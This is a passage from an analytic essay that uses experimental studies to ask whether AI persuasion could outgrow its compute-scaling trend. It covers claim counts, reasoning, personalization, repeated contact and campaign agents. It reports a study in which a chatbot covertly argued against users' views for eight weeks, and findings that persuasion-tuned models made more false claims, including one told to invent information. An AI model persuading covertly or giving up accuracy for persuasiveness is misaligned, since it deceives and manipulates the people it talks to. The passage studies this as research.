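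To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far opinions moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this most when it had only the plain instruction. The fact-based instruction may have displaced a technique that worked better, but the ratings can't prove this, because a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who already seem to agree.

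Newer models may also need less prompting to use facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* reused a persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the 2025 conversation studies with a newer chatbot. The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the average across the 2025 studies. The paper did not test old and new models side by side, so the difference could have other causes. But if developers' training makes models fact-heavy, the products already include part of the gain from prompting, so prompting can't add that part again.

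Instructions therefore shift the level of persuasiveness by an amount that varies by model and can be negative. They can also change how models rank. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model under the plain instruction and the least persuasive under the fact-based one.

### How far more claims can go

The 2025 estimate of 0.30 points per claim is an average, and it cannot hold for any number of claims. In the roughly logarithmic relationship from the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, each doubling of claims adds the same number of points. If claims caused the whole 4.2-point gap between the unrestricted AI, with about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed one, with about 12, then

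effect = constant + 3.7 × ln(claims),

because 4.2 ÷ ln(37/12) ≈ 3.7. An extra claim is then worth 3.7 divided by the number already made. That is 0.31 points at 12 claims, close to the 2025 average, but 0.10 at 37 and 0.04 at 100.

On this curve, doubling the AI's 13.9-point effect would take about 1,500 claims. The unrestricted AI used about 50 words per claim, so it would have to write nearly 80,000 words, about the length of a novel.

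A denser style would help only up to a point. Suppose someone reads 240 words a minute for 14 minutes, the median length of these conversations, without ever stopping to reply. They could read about 3,400 words. If every ten words contained a new claim, that would be about 340 claims, and the effect would rise by

3.7 × ln(340/37) ≈ 8 points.

This is a generous estimate, because claims probably caused less than the full 4.2 points and few people could absorb a new claim every two and a half seconds. So within a single conversation, gains from adding claims run out well below superhuman persuasion in the strong sense.

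The quality of claims can improve even when their number is limited. Coached debaters tied with the slowed AI, which suggests that better-chosen facts can make up for a smaller number. How much this could add to persuasion is unknown, but once a model has found the most relevant fact for a given listener, a better model can only add the next most relevant one.

Giving people more facts may also do little to change what they do. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that strategies from which people said they learned more also tended to change opinions more (correlation 0.85), but did not tend to produce more signatures (−0.16).

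### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 studies, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose.

| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Share of claims rated accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 |
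| Reward-model selection, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy in the most persuasive models. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In the 500 conversations that the statistical model ranked highest, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

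The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling Meta's 405-billion-parameter model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, and once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false claims made no further difference. More likely, a model that has to produce 25 claims runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts to guess.

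Inaccuracy is thus a side effect of pushing models to make more claims, so a company could reduce it without necessarily losing persuasiveness. Imitation raised accuracy by almost 5 points without making the model less persuasive. But companies may have little commercial incentive to improve accuracy, because participants in the 2026 experiments rarely noticed false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion in those experiments, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

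### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem before replying, which could let it plan a conversation several turns ahead. It could find out what the listener knows and values, then choose which argument to make. If this skill improved with each model generation, the slope of the persuasiveness trend could increase.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of planning with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows how each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety and the speed of AI development. The target doesn't know four of these nine facts. It would choose the persuader's preferred proposal after learning two particular missing facts, but a different one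 after learning all four, so the persuader must decide which facts to reveal.

In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest it had to ask. The first target was a computer program that changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. The results for human persuaders against this program came from an earlier version of the experiment, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind? (2025)*, with 124 people. In later experiments the targets were people, who either played a role with assigned values or followed their own.

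| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover the program's information and preferences, it did no better than someone revealing facts at random. When it had to discover what people knew and wanted, it did at least as well as human persuaders, though the differences could be chance. With role-playing targets in this condition, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and revealed 4.4 facts, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. People often volunteered what they wanted and put up with irrelevant information, so o3 did not need to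 plan.

o3's strength, like that of the other chatbots, was supplying a lot of information. Some groups were small, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues also never ran o3 without reasoning, so they could not measure what reasoning added.

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) switched reasoning on and off in AI persuaders, but the listeners were also AI models. The persuaders argued for wrong answers to factual questions that the listeners had first answered correctly. When listeners couldn't see the reasoning, turning it on changed three models' success rates by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 percentage points. Showing the reasoning to listeners raised success by 21 points on average. But replacing it with meaningless padding of the same length produced most of that gain, and repeating the conclusion over and over worked even better. AI listeners apparently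 give way to long messages, so these results are weak evidence about people.

In an experiment with 752 participants, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found that showing an AI's reasoning, whether brief or long, increased participants' trust in the AI and their agreement with its recommendations. A company gets this effect once, by choosing to display the reasoning, so it would be a level shift rather than a change in the trend's slope.

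The evidence on reasoning is thin. No published experiment appears to have compared the same model with reasoning on and off in conversations with people, and no evidence so far suggests that the slope has changed. The 2026 experiments on expert persuaders used some of the strongest models available, but they do not fill this gap because their AI replied in under a second, which left almost no time to reason first.

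## Whether personalization could break the trend

Many forecasts of superhuman persuasion assume that an AI with information about its listener will find the argument that works on that person. Alexander's imagined persuader must know who would respond to Clinton's charm and who would respond to a favorite writer. Kokotajlo expected software to learn which arguments move which types of people, and Amodei warns of models that have information about a person's daily life. Campaigners call this tailoring microtargeting. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes the fear that language models connected to databases of personal data could mass-produce microtargeted messages.

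### Personal data in conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information in their 2025 conversation studies:

- In the first study, the software added the participant's starting rating, and the reason they had written for it, to the model's instructions.
- In the second, the researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. Besides the rating and the reason, this covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person.
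- In the second and third, they trained the reward model on the same kinds of information. In new conversations, it received the participant's details half of the time, at random.

Averaged over all methods and studies, personal information added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. No method added more than 1 point in any study. The gain is probably real, since the interval excludes zero, but on the trend line it is worth only

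0.43 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 0.27 orders of magnitude

of extra compute. That is slightly less than a doubling, or about five months of growth.

The 0.43 points measure what a personal file adds to about seven turns of conversation, not the whole value of knowing the listener, because every chatbot learned something about the participant as they talked. If someone objects that free buses would cost too much, the model can answer that point without knowing their age or party.

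The reward model comes closest to Kokotajlo's prediction, since it used tens of thousands of conversations to learn which replies persuaded which people. But it never chose between persuasion strategies, so it could not offer facts to one person and a story to another.

### Tailored messages

Hackenburg and Margetts tested microtargeting in single messages with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each person outside the control group a 200-word argument on the spot for one of four policy positions. Some messages used one to nine facts about the reader, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Others used no personal facts, and others used incorrect ones. The researchers told GPT-4 to hide the tailoring.

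| Issue | Tailored to the reader (pp) | Not tailored (pp) | Tailored to the wrong profile (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO they did clearly worse. More data did not clearly help either. Each extra fact added 0.13 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

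Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive argument for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4 may also misrepresent what particular groups believe, or it may write to a stereotype based on a group's most common view. The last two explanations fit the poor results for wrongly tailored messages, which suggest that a poorly matched appeal can persuade less than a general one.

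Argyle and colleagues also found that GPT-4 messages based on the reader's background and opinions did no better than generic ones. Their two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, tested whether the messages changed people's views on immigration or on politics in school classrooms.

These null results are consistent with the small gain in conversations. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points. In the Hackenburg and Margetts experiment, the margin of error around the average difference runs from roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points, which includes 0.43.

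### Why some studies found more

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports the best-known evidence for a large gain from personalization. Its 900 participants each defended an assigned side in a debate of about ten minutes. Some opponents, human or AI, knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by 81% relative to a human opponent who lacked them. Without them, it raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents who had the facts did no better than those who didn't.

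The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal facts than without them. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found an error in that calculation. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment does not establish any gain from personalization.

The 48.7% rise in odds in the debates corresponds very roughly to 0.22 standard deviations of opinion. The 0.43-point gain in the conversation studies is about 0.02 standard deviations, if ratings on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The debates therefore suggest a gain more than ten times as large, but their interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.45, which includes the smaller gain. Each of the four combinations of opponent and information had only 150 debates, so the much larger British studies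 deserve far more weight.

Personalization can also look effective when researchers have no unpersonalized AI to compare it with. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every persuasive chatbot had access to participants' political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. The fourth included a group whose chatbot did not personalize its answers, and the researchers found no significant difference between personalized and unpersonalized chatbots. Similarly, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a finding that personalized AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 20% for two months. That is the effect of the whole conversation, and the tailoring may have contributed little to it.

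Researchers also disagree about which kind of personal data to use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT match messages to readers' personality or ideology. People rated the matched messages as more persuasive, and some outcomes, such as how much they were willing to pay, also improved. Matz and Teeny argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had found no effect from personalization because they used simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits.

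Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that party, race and age strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can obtain such data. They added that they had measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies cited against them. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that campaigns can benefit from microtargeting today. It is a weaker objection to the forecasts, because an AI that talks to someone every day could learn about their personality without buying a voter file.

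Yazan and colleagues tested tailoring on a topic nobody had a prior opinion about. Their 407 participants read about an invented city whose experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. It told some participants it would explain things through their work, studies or hobbies, and it chose analogies to match. With some it was also warm, using praise and emojis.

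The plain, neutral version reduced confidence in the experts most. Tailoring and warmth each made the AI less persuasive, and using both did no better than using neither. The arguments were the same in every version, so the experiment did not test whether an AI could choose a better argument for each listener.

### How much listeners differ

As in the earlier example of the three persuaders, tailoring can help only if people differ in what persuades them. To see how much the choice of argument can matter, suppose an AI can argue for free buses on grounds of cost or fairness. Half the audience responds better to the cost argument and half to the fairness argument, and each argument, if given to everyone, moves the audience by 8 points on average.

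| Listeners | Effect of the better-suited argument (pp) | Effect of the other argument (pp) | Average if the AI always picks the better-suited one (pp) | Average if it does so 60% of the time (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond alike | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Differ slightly | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Differ greatly | 14 | 2 | 14 | 9.2 |
| Respond to only one argument | 16 | 0 | 16 | 9.6 |

Even perfect knowledge of listeners adds nothing if they all respond alike. With two kinds of listener and no argument that repels anyone, it can at most double the effect, which happens when each kind is moved by only one of two arguments. More kinds would raise this limit. With four kinds, each moved by only one of four arguments, perfect matching would quadruple the effect.

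The last column shows that an AI that often guesses wrong gains little even when listeners differ greatly, so the measured gain of 0.43 points is ambiguous. An AI that always chose correctly would gain that much if the two arguments differed by only 0.86 points for each listener. An AI that chose correctly 55% of the time would gain the same amount if they differed by 8.6 points. In the first case almost nothing is left to gain, but in the second an AI that guessed more accurately could gain several more points.

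Hackenburg and colleagues favor the first reading, that people differ little in which messages move them. Argyle and colleagues' results support it, because the gaps between message types were generally similar for people who started with different opinions. Coppock and colleagues' results also support it, because Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to campaign ads by similar amounts. However, Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier work by Tappin and colleagues in which microtargeting on demographic and political traits beat other strategies, but only on some issues.

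The 2026 experiments on expert persuaders are less informative about personalization than they seem. Only two of 14 listener traits, starting opinion and knowledge of the issue, significantly changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that the lead was fairly uniform, but not that the same argument works best on everyone. Traits that predict how far someone will move can still help a campaign decide whom to talk to. For example, people who initially disagree tend to move further than average, and a campaign can find them with a single survey question.

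A long conversation also makes it less important to choose the right argument for each person. Suppose the listeners in the example differ greatly and the effects of the two arguments add up. A chatbot that made both arguments to everyone would move each person by 16 points, while one that made only the better argument for each person would move them by 14. Current chatbots make dozens of claims in a conversation, so they may include the right argument without knowing which one it is. Personalization should matter more when the AI must be brief, as in speech, though it did not help in the 200-word messages.

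Knowing the listener can help a persuader a great deal when the listener's values determine which facts are relevant. In Moore and colleagues' planning game, o3 did far better with people who followed their own values if it was shown what they knew and wanted, though few games tested this. A listener's values might also determine which facts matter in a decision about a job or a large purchase, but perhaps less clearly in an opinion about bus fares.

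### Months of remembered conversation

Most of the personal information in these experiments would fit on a short form. An AI that remembered months of conversation with someone would have a record of which arguments that person had accepted or rejected. No published experiment has measured whether such a record makes an AI better at changing that person's opinions.

The closest test of whether personalization could break the trend is a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long survey, and the control group's had no information about the person. Participants in the first two groups noticed the personalization, but they felt no closer to the chatbot than the control group did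 and were no more willing to accept impossible suggestions from it.

After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap narrowed over the week. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The memory group's reluctance may instead be due to its chatbot's instructions to personalize, which the control group's chatbot didn't have.

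Two results suggest that the effect could grow over time. The number of personal details people shared grew faster in the memory group, so a chatbot with a memory may gather better data as people use it. That group also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a final task, although this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. Neither result measures persuasion. Each person's conversations with a chatbot totaled less than two hours, whereas Amodei's warning concerns months or years.

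This gap leaves the forecast possible but is not evidence for it. A long memory would help the AI choose the right argument for each person more often, but that matters only if people differ greatly in what persuades them, and most of the evidence so far suggests that they don't. Researchers could test this by giving people the same assistant for several months, with memory turned on for only half of them, and then having it argue for randomly chosen policies. If the two groups changed their views by similar amounts, that would be strong evidence against the forecasters' claim.

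Even if personalization proved to help, it would probably raise persuasion by a fixed amount rather than steepen the trend, because once an AI reliably picks the best argument for each person, knowing them better adds nothing. The trend could steepen for a while if each larger model were better at reading people than the last, but the total gain would still be limited by how much listeners differ. With two kinds of listener, personalization could at most double the effect. Doubling the 13.9 points measured in 2026 would move an undecided person from 50 to about 78.

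## Whether repeated contact and autonomous agents could break the trend

Nearly all measurements of AI persuasion come from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot once, for about ten minutes. Many forecasts concern much longer contact. Barnes describes a companion bot that spends months with its user, and Amodei fears models that influence people for years. Other forecasts involve agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and could choose whom to approach, when and how.

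Such systems might matter more than any improvement in the model itself. A persuader's effect on a whole population is roughly

share of people reached × effect of one conversation × share of that effect that lasts.

The trend with model size describes only the middle factor, the effect of a single conversation. Agents could raise the first factor and repeated contact could raise the last, so AI's influence could grow several-fold even if the effect of a single conversation kept following its existing trend.

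### How quickly the effect fades

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again a month after the first of the 2025 conversation studies and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested short chats during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

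The longest follow-up comes from the experiments on expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all participants, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people in the three opinion experiments rated their policies again. This was five to ten months after their conversations, and about ten months for most people.

| Persuader | Effect straight after (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | 95% interval at follow-up |
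|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, but both percentages come from small, uncertain numbers, so they don't show that AI keeps a larger share of its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions formed with less thought tend to fade sooner.

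The 1.9 points that remained after ten months also help to address an old worry that participants in these experiments simply tell researchers what they seem to want, since few people would keep that up for so long. However, the researchers had not planned the follow-up, and nearly a third of the participants did not return. Return rates were about the same for people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human.

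The follow-ups suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and that a small remainder lasts much longer. If the effect kept shrinking by 61% a month, as it did in the first, less than 0.01% of it would be left after ten months, rather than the 14% observed. The studies used different models and issues, so this decay curve is approximate.

Fading also shrinks what larger models can achieve. If about 15% of the trend's 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute lasts, the durable gain is

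1.59 × 0.15 ≈ 0.2 points.

### What repeated conversations could add

Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* that an AI need not persuade anyone permanently if the person comes back before the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations only sustain an effect or make it grow, which matters a great deal for whether repeated contact could break the trend.

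Suppose someone discusses the same policy with an AI once a month for a year. If 1.9 points of the 12.9-point effect last and the other 11 fade, with 28% of the fading part left after a month, then about 5 points remain after one month (1.9 + 0.28 × 11). That is 39% of 12.9, which matches the one-month result.

| Assumption | After the twelfth conversation (pp) | One month later (pp) | Ten months later (pp) |
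|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation only restores the effect of the first | 12.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| The effects add up in full | 38 | 27 | 23 |

In the first case, the AI keeps an undecided person between about 55 and 63 on the scale for as long as the conversations continue. In the second, it moves the same person from 50 to 88 within a year. On the trend line, a shift that large in one conversation would take about 16 orders of magnitude more compute, so if the effects of repeated conversations added up in full, that would be the largest break in the trend anyone has proposed.

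Full addition is unlikely. An AI will probably use its best arguments first, and the second conversation can only offer the next best. The roughly logarithmic relationship between claims and persuasion gives a more cautious estimate. If 12 conversations contained 12 times as many distinct claims as one, and people remembered them all, the effect would rise by

3.7 × ln(12) ≈ 9 points,

to about 22. People may also grow warier of a persuader they meet often. In the 2025 quiz experiment with paid persuaders, Claude's lead over the humans shrank from about 13 points to 4 within ten questions, although there the AI was misleading people about half the time.

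### Eight weeks of covert argument

The first long experiment on this question points to a small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, gave it to 3,160 people, and randomly divided them into three groups. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this change, but people in one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

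Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the covert effect would be at most about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could therefore be zero, but is unlikely to be more than about a third of that of one open conversation.

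The covert chatbot had two months to persuade people, while the open one had a few minutes. Simon, who co-wrote the review of AI and elections with Altay, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. The covert chatbot was closer to manipulation because it concealed its purpose, but the concealment did not make up for having fewer chances to argue.

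Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion is sound for general-purpose assistants, whose users mostly want help with something else. It is less certain for companions, because the small effect has at least two possible explanations. People may resist arguments that a familiar chatbot slips into conversation, in which case a companion would also fail to persuade them. Or they may have heard very little of the argument because they seldom mention economic policy, in which case a companion that brought up politics every evening could be much more persuasive.

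The experiment also differed from Barnes's companion bot scenario, in which the bot would influence people much as a partner does. A partner argues openly about many things, and the other person cares what they think. The experiment's chatbot waited for one subject to come up and hid its opinion, so even after eight weeks it had little in common with a partner.

The group that had the open conversation had already used the chatbot for two months, so if familiarity alone greatly increased an AI's influence, that one conversation should have had an unusually large effect. Its effect was 21 points, close to the 20.3 points that chatbots achieved on college fees in the American experiments by Chen and colleagues, with people who had no previous contact with them. The policies differed, so a modest benefit from familiarity could have gone unnoticed, but a large one probably would not. The comparison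 doesn't test the effect of attachment to a chatbot, which is very different from using one for ordinary tasks.

The result also bears on Altman's fear that one popular model might shift the world's views by accident. Suppose the 1-point effect is real, repeats in full every eight weeks and never fades. After a year, or 6.5 such periods, users would have moved by 6.5 points. If 30% of people used the model, the whole population would have moved by about 2 points:

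0.30 × 6.5 ≈ 2.

That would be enough to matter, and no rival campaign would be countering it. But each assumption is generous, and a model slanted only by accident would presumably argue less persistently than one its makers had told to persuade.

### Actions do not fade

A persuader who wants a signature, a donation or a vote needs an opinion to last only until the person acts, so the petition experiments are important for judging short-lived effects. Hackenburg and colleagues ran them with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign on an outside website, and the researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

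Besides winning signatures, the AI raised donations to the organization behind the petition by 8 pence per person in the first study. Participants could later switch their donation to another charity, and those who had talked to the AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. The AI also got people to click a screen repeatedly to earn more for the cause, but that effect came partly from one petition, about child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it.

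As in the first study, effects on opinion did not predict effects on signing. Across the eight strategies in the second study, the correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. The choice of strategy also mattered much less for signing than for opinion. The weakest strategy for signing, supplying facts about the issue, raised it by 16.2 points, and the best, a combination of all the others, raised it by 23.7. The strongest strategy for changing opinions had more than ten times the effect of the weakest.

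Hackenburg and colleagues infer that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle to moving them to act, since almost any competent appeal works once they are listening. The compute trend measures only opinions, so this inference weakens the case for using it to forecast AI's political influence.

Someone persuaded to act once may not be willing to do it again. In the donation experiment, AI raised far more than professional canvassers on the day. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could give any part of it to the same charity. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, so a fundraiser who wanted another gift would have to ask again.

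### How much reach matters

Suppose that 5% of voters have one conversation with an AI as persuasive as those in the expert experiments. The average opinion among all voters moves by

0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.6 points

straight away, and by

0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 points

several months later. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reach, using the 39% that remained after a month in 2025 for the middle column.

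| Voters who have one conversation | Straight after (pp) | One month later (pp) | Five to ten months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 12.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

These are shifts in the average rating of a policy, not in votes, and people are usually harder to move on candidates they already know. The estimates also assume that nobody argues the other side. If a rival's AI reached as many people and were equally persuasive, the shifts would largely cancel.

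With 5% reach, a model with ten times the compute would add 0.08 points to the immediate shift (0.05 × 1.59). Reaching one more voter in every hundred would add 0.13 points. A persuader would therefore gain more by reaching a few more voters than by waiting for a much larger model, which is the sceptics' argument about exposure. For the same reason, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate receiving a message from accepting it when they estimate the cost of persuading a voter in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A better model helps mainly with acceptance.

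Repeated conversations would change these figures only to the extent that their effects add up. If 5% of voters talked to the AI every month and each conversation only restored the effect of the previous one, the average shift would stay between 0.3 and 0.6 points all year. If the effects added up fully, the shift would reach 1.9 points. If the AI also reached 30% of voters instead of 5%, the shift would exceed 11 points, far more than researchers have found for political advertising. Only a widely used companion or assistant could plausibly reach so many people so often, so long-term relationships with AI are the part of the forecast most worth testing.

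### What agents add

The simplest way for an agent to improve its reach is to choose whom it talks to. In the 2025 studies, people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 on average, so an agent that talked only to opponents would have about 1.6 times the effect on opinion per conversation. If it wanted signatures or votes, it would do better to look for people who already agree, since most of the extra signatures came from them.

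Timing could matter even more. Someone who talks to an AI ten months before an election retains about 1.9 of the 12.9 points, while someone who talks to it the evening before retains nearly all of them. Suppose an agent reached 5% of voters in the last days and chose only opponents. The average shift would be

0.05 × 12.9 × 1.6 ≈ 1 point,

about ten times the lasting shift from reaching a random 5% early in the year. The model would be no more persuasive than before.

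Human campaigns already choose their audience and concentrate their spending near polling day. An agent would lower the cost of doing this through conversation. The professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the AI systems that campaigns now use for texting can hold thousands in a day.

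Agents can also use several channels. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper summary, describes an experiment in which AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female AI voices were about equally persuasive, and the outcome depended on the topic and the person who answered. Persuasion by phone can therefore already be automated, although AI may lose much of its lead over people in speech.

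Many copies of an AI can pose as a crowd, which no single persuader can do. A person who hears the same view from ten apparent strangers may take it for common opinion. The scenario of the politician with a disloyal adviser relies on a similar trick. Experiments that pair one participant with one chatbot don't test the effect of an apparent crowd.

Repeated contact by autonomous agents faces several obstacles. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms and messaging systems check who their users are, and will probably check more strictly as AI improves. People may also object to being contacted this way. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that Americans and Britons judge campaigns more harshly both for trying to persuade them and for using AI to do it. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive in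 experiments, but the participants had already agreed to read it. Voters who dislike being contacted by a machine can delete the message, which would reduce the campaign's reach.

### Agents in campaigns and influence operations

Campaigns have begun to use these systems, but there is much better evidence about what the systems do than about whether they work. In Wisconsin's 2026 election for a state supreme court seat, two organizations, Defend Our Courts and Convos, set up an AI assistant that texted undecided voters and offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that Taylor won, but many other things influence an election, so the result doesn't show that the assistant helped. Defend Our Courts had backed three winning judges in Pennsylvania the year before, so it may choose races in which its side already has a good chance.

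By the midterm elections in November 2026, a growing number of campaigns were trying the same approach. One belonged to Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard. The systems record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate the candidate, talk to thousands of people at once and pass on what they learn for use in later messages. Some people in the political texting business expected AI to transform campaigning, while others thought it would not rescue a medium that voters find annoying.

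These systems are only partly autonomous, because the campaigns supply the approved material, the instructions and, in the Wisconsin case, the audience. An agent that designed and tested its own campaign and chose new targets would be far more autonomous than any system in these reports.

The clearest figures on response are discouraging for the campaigns. In Tadepalli (2026), *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay written after the midterms, one campaign's chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they targeted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of a million voters, that is 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 long exchanges. Even if everyone who replied moved by the full 12.9 points, the average among targeted voters would rise by only

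0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points.

Counting only the long exchanges, the shift is 0.02 to 0.04 points. A campaign that wanted 5% of voters to have a long exchange would need 15 to 30 rounds of messages if each round worked as well as the first. It would need more in practice, because the most willing people answer early. Those who answer are probably also more sympathetic to the campaign than average, so the chatbots may be better at getting supporters to vote than at winning over opponents.

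Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion were working, it would have shown up in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in important races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and these advertisements don't converse with voters. A shift of 0.2 points would also be too small to detect next to a four-point polling error, so the election would have looked the same whether or not the text conversations persuaded the people who had them. His evidence on response rates is much stronger and is enough to explain why nobody noticed an effect.

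A campaign could measure its effect cheaply by withholding its messages from a random tenth of its target list, then comparing the two groups' turnout in public voting records or polling both. None of the accounts of these campaigns reports such a comparison.

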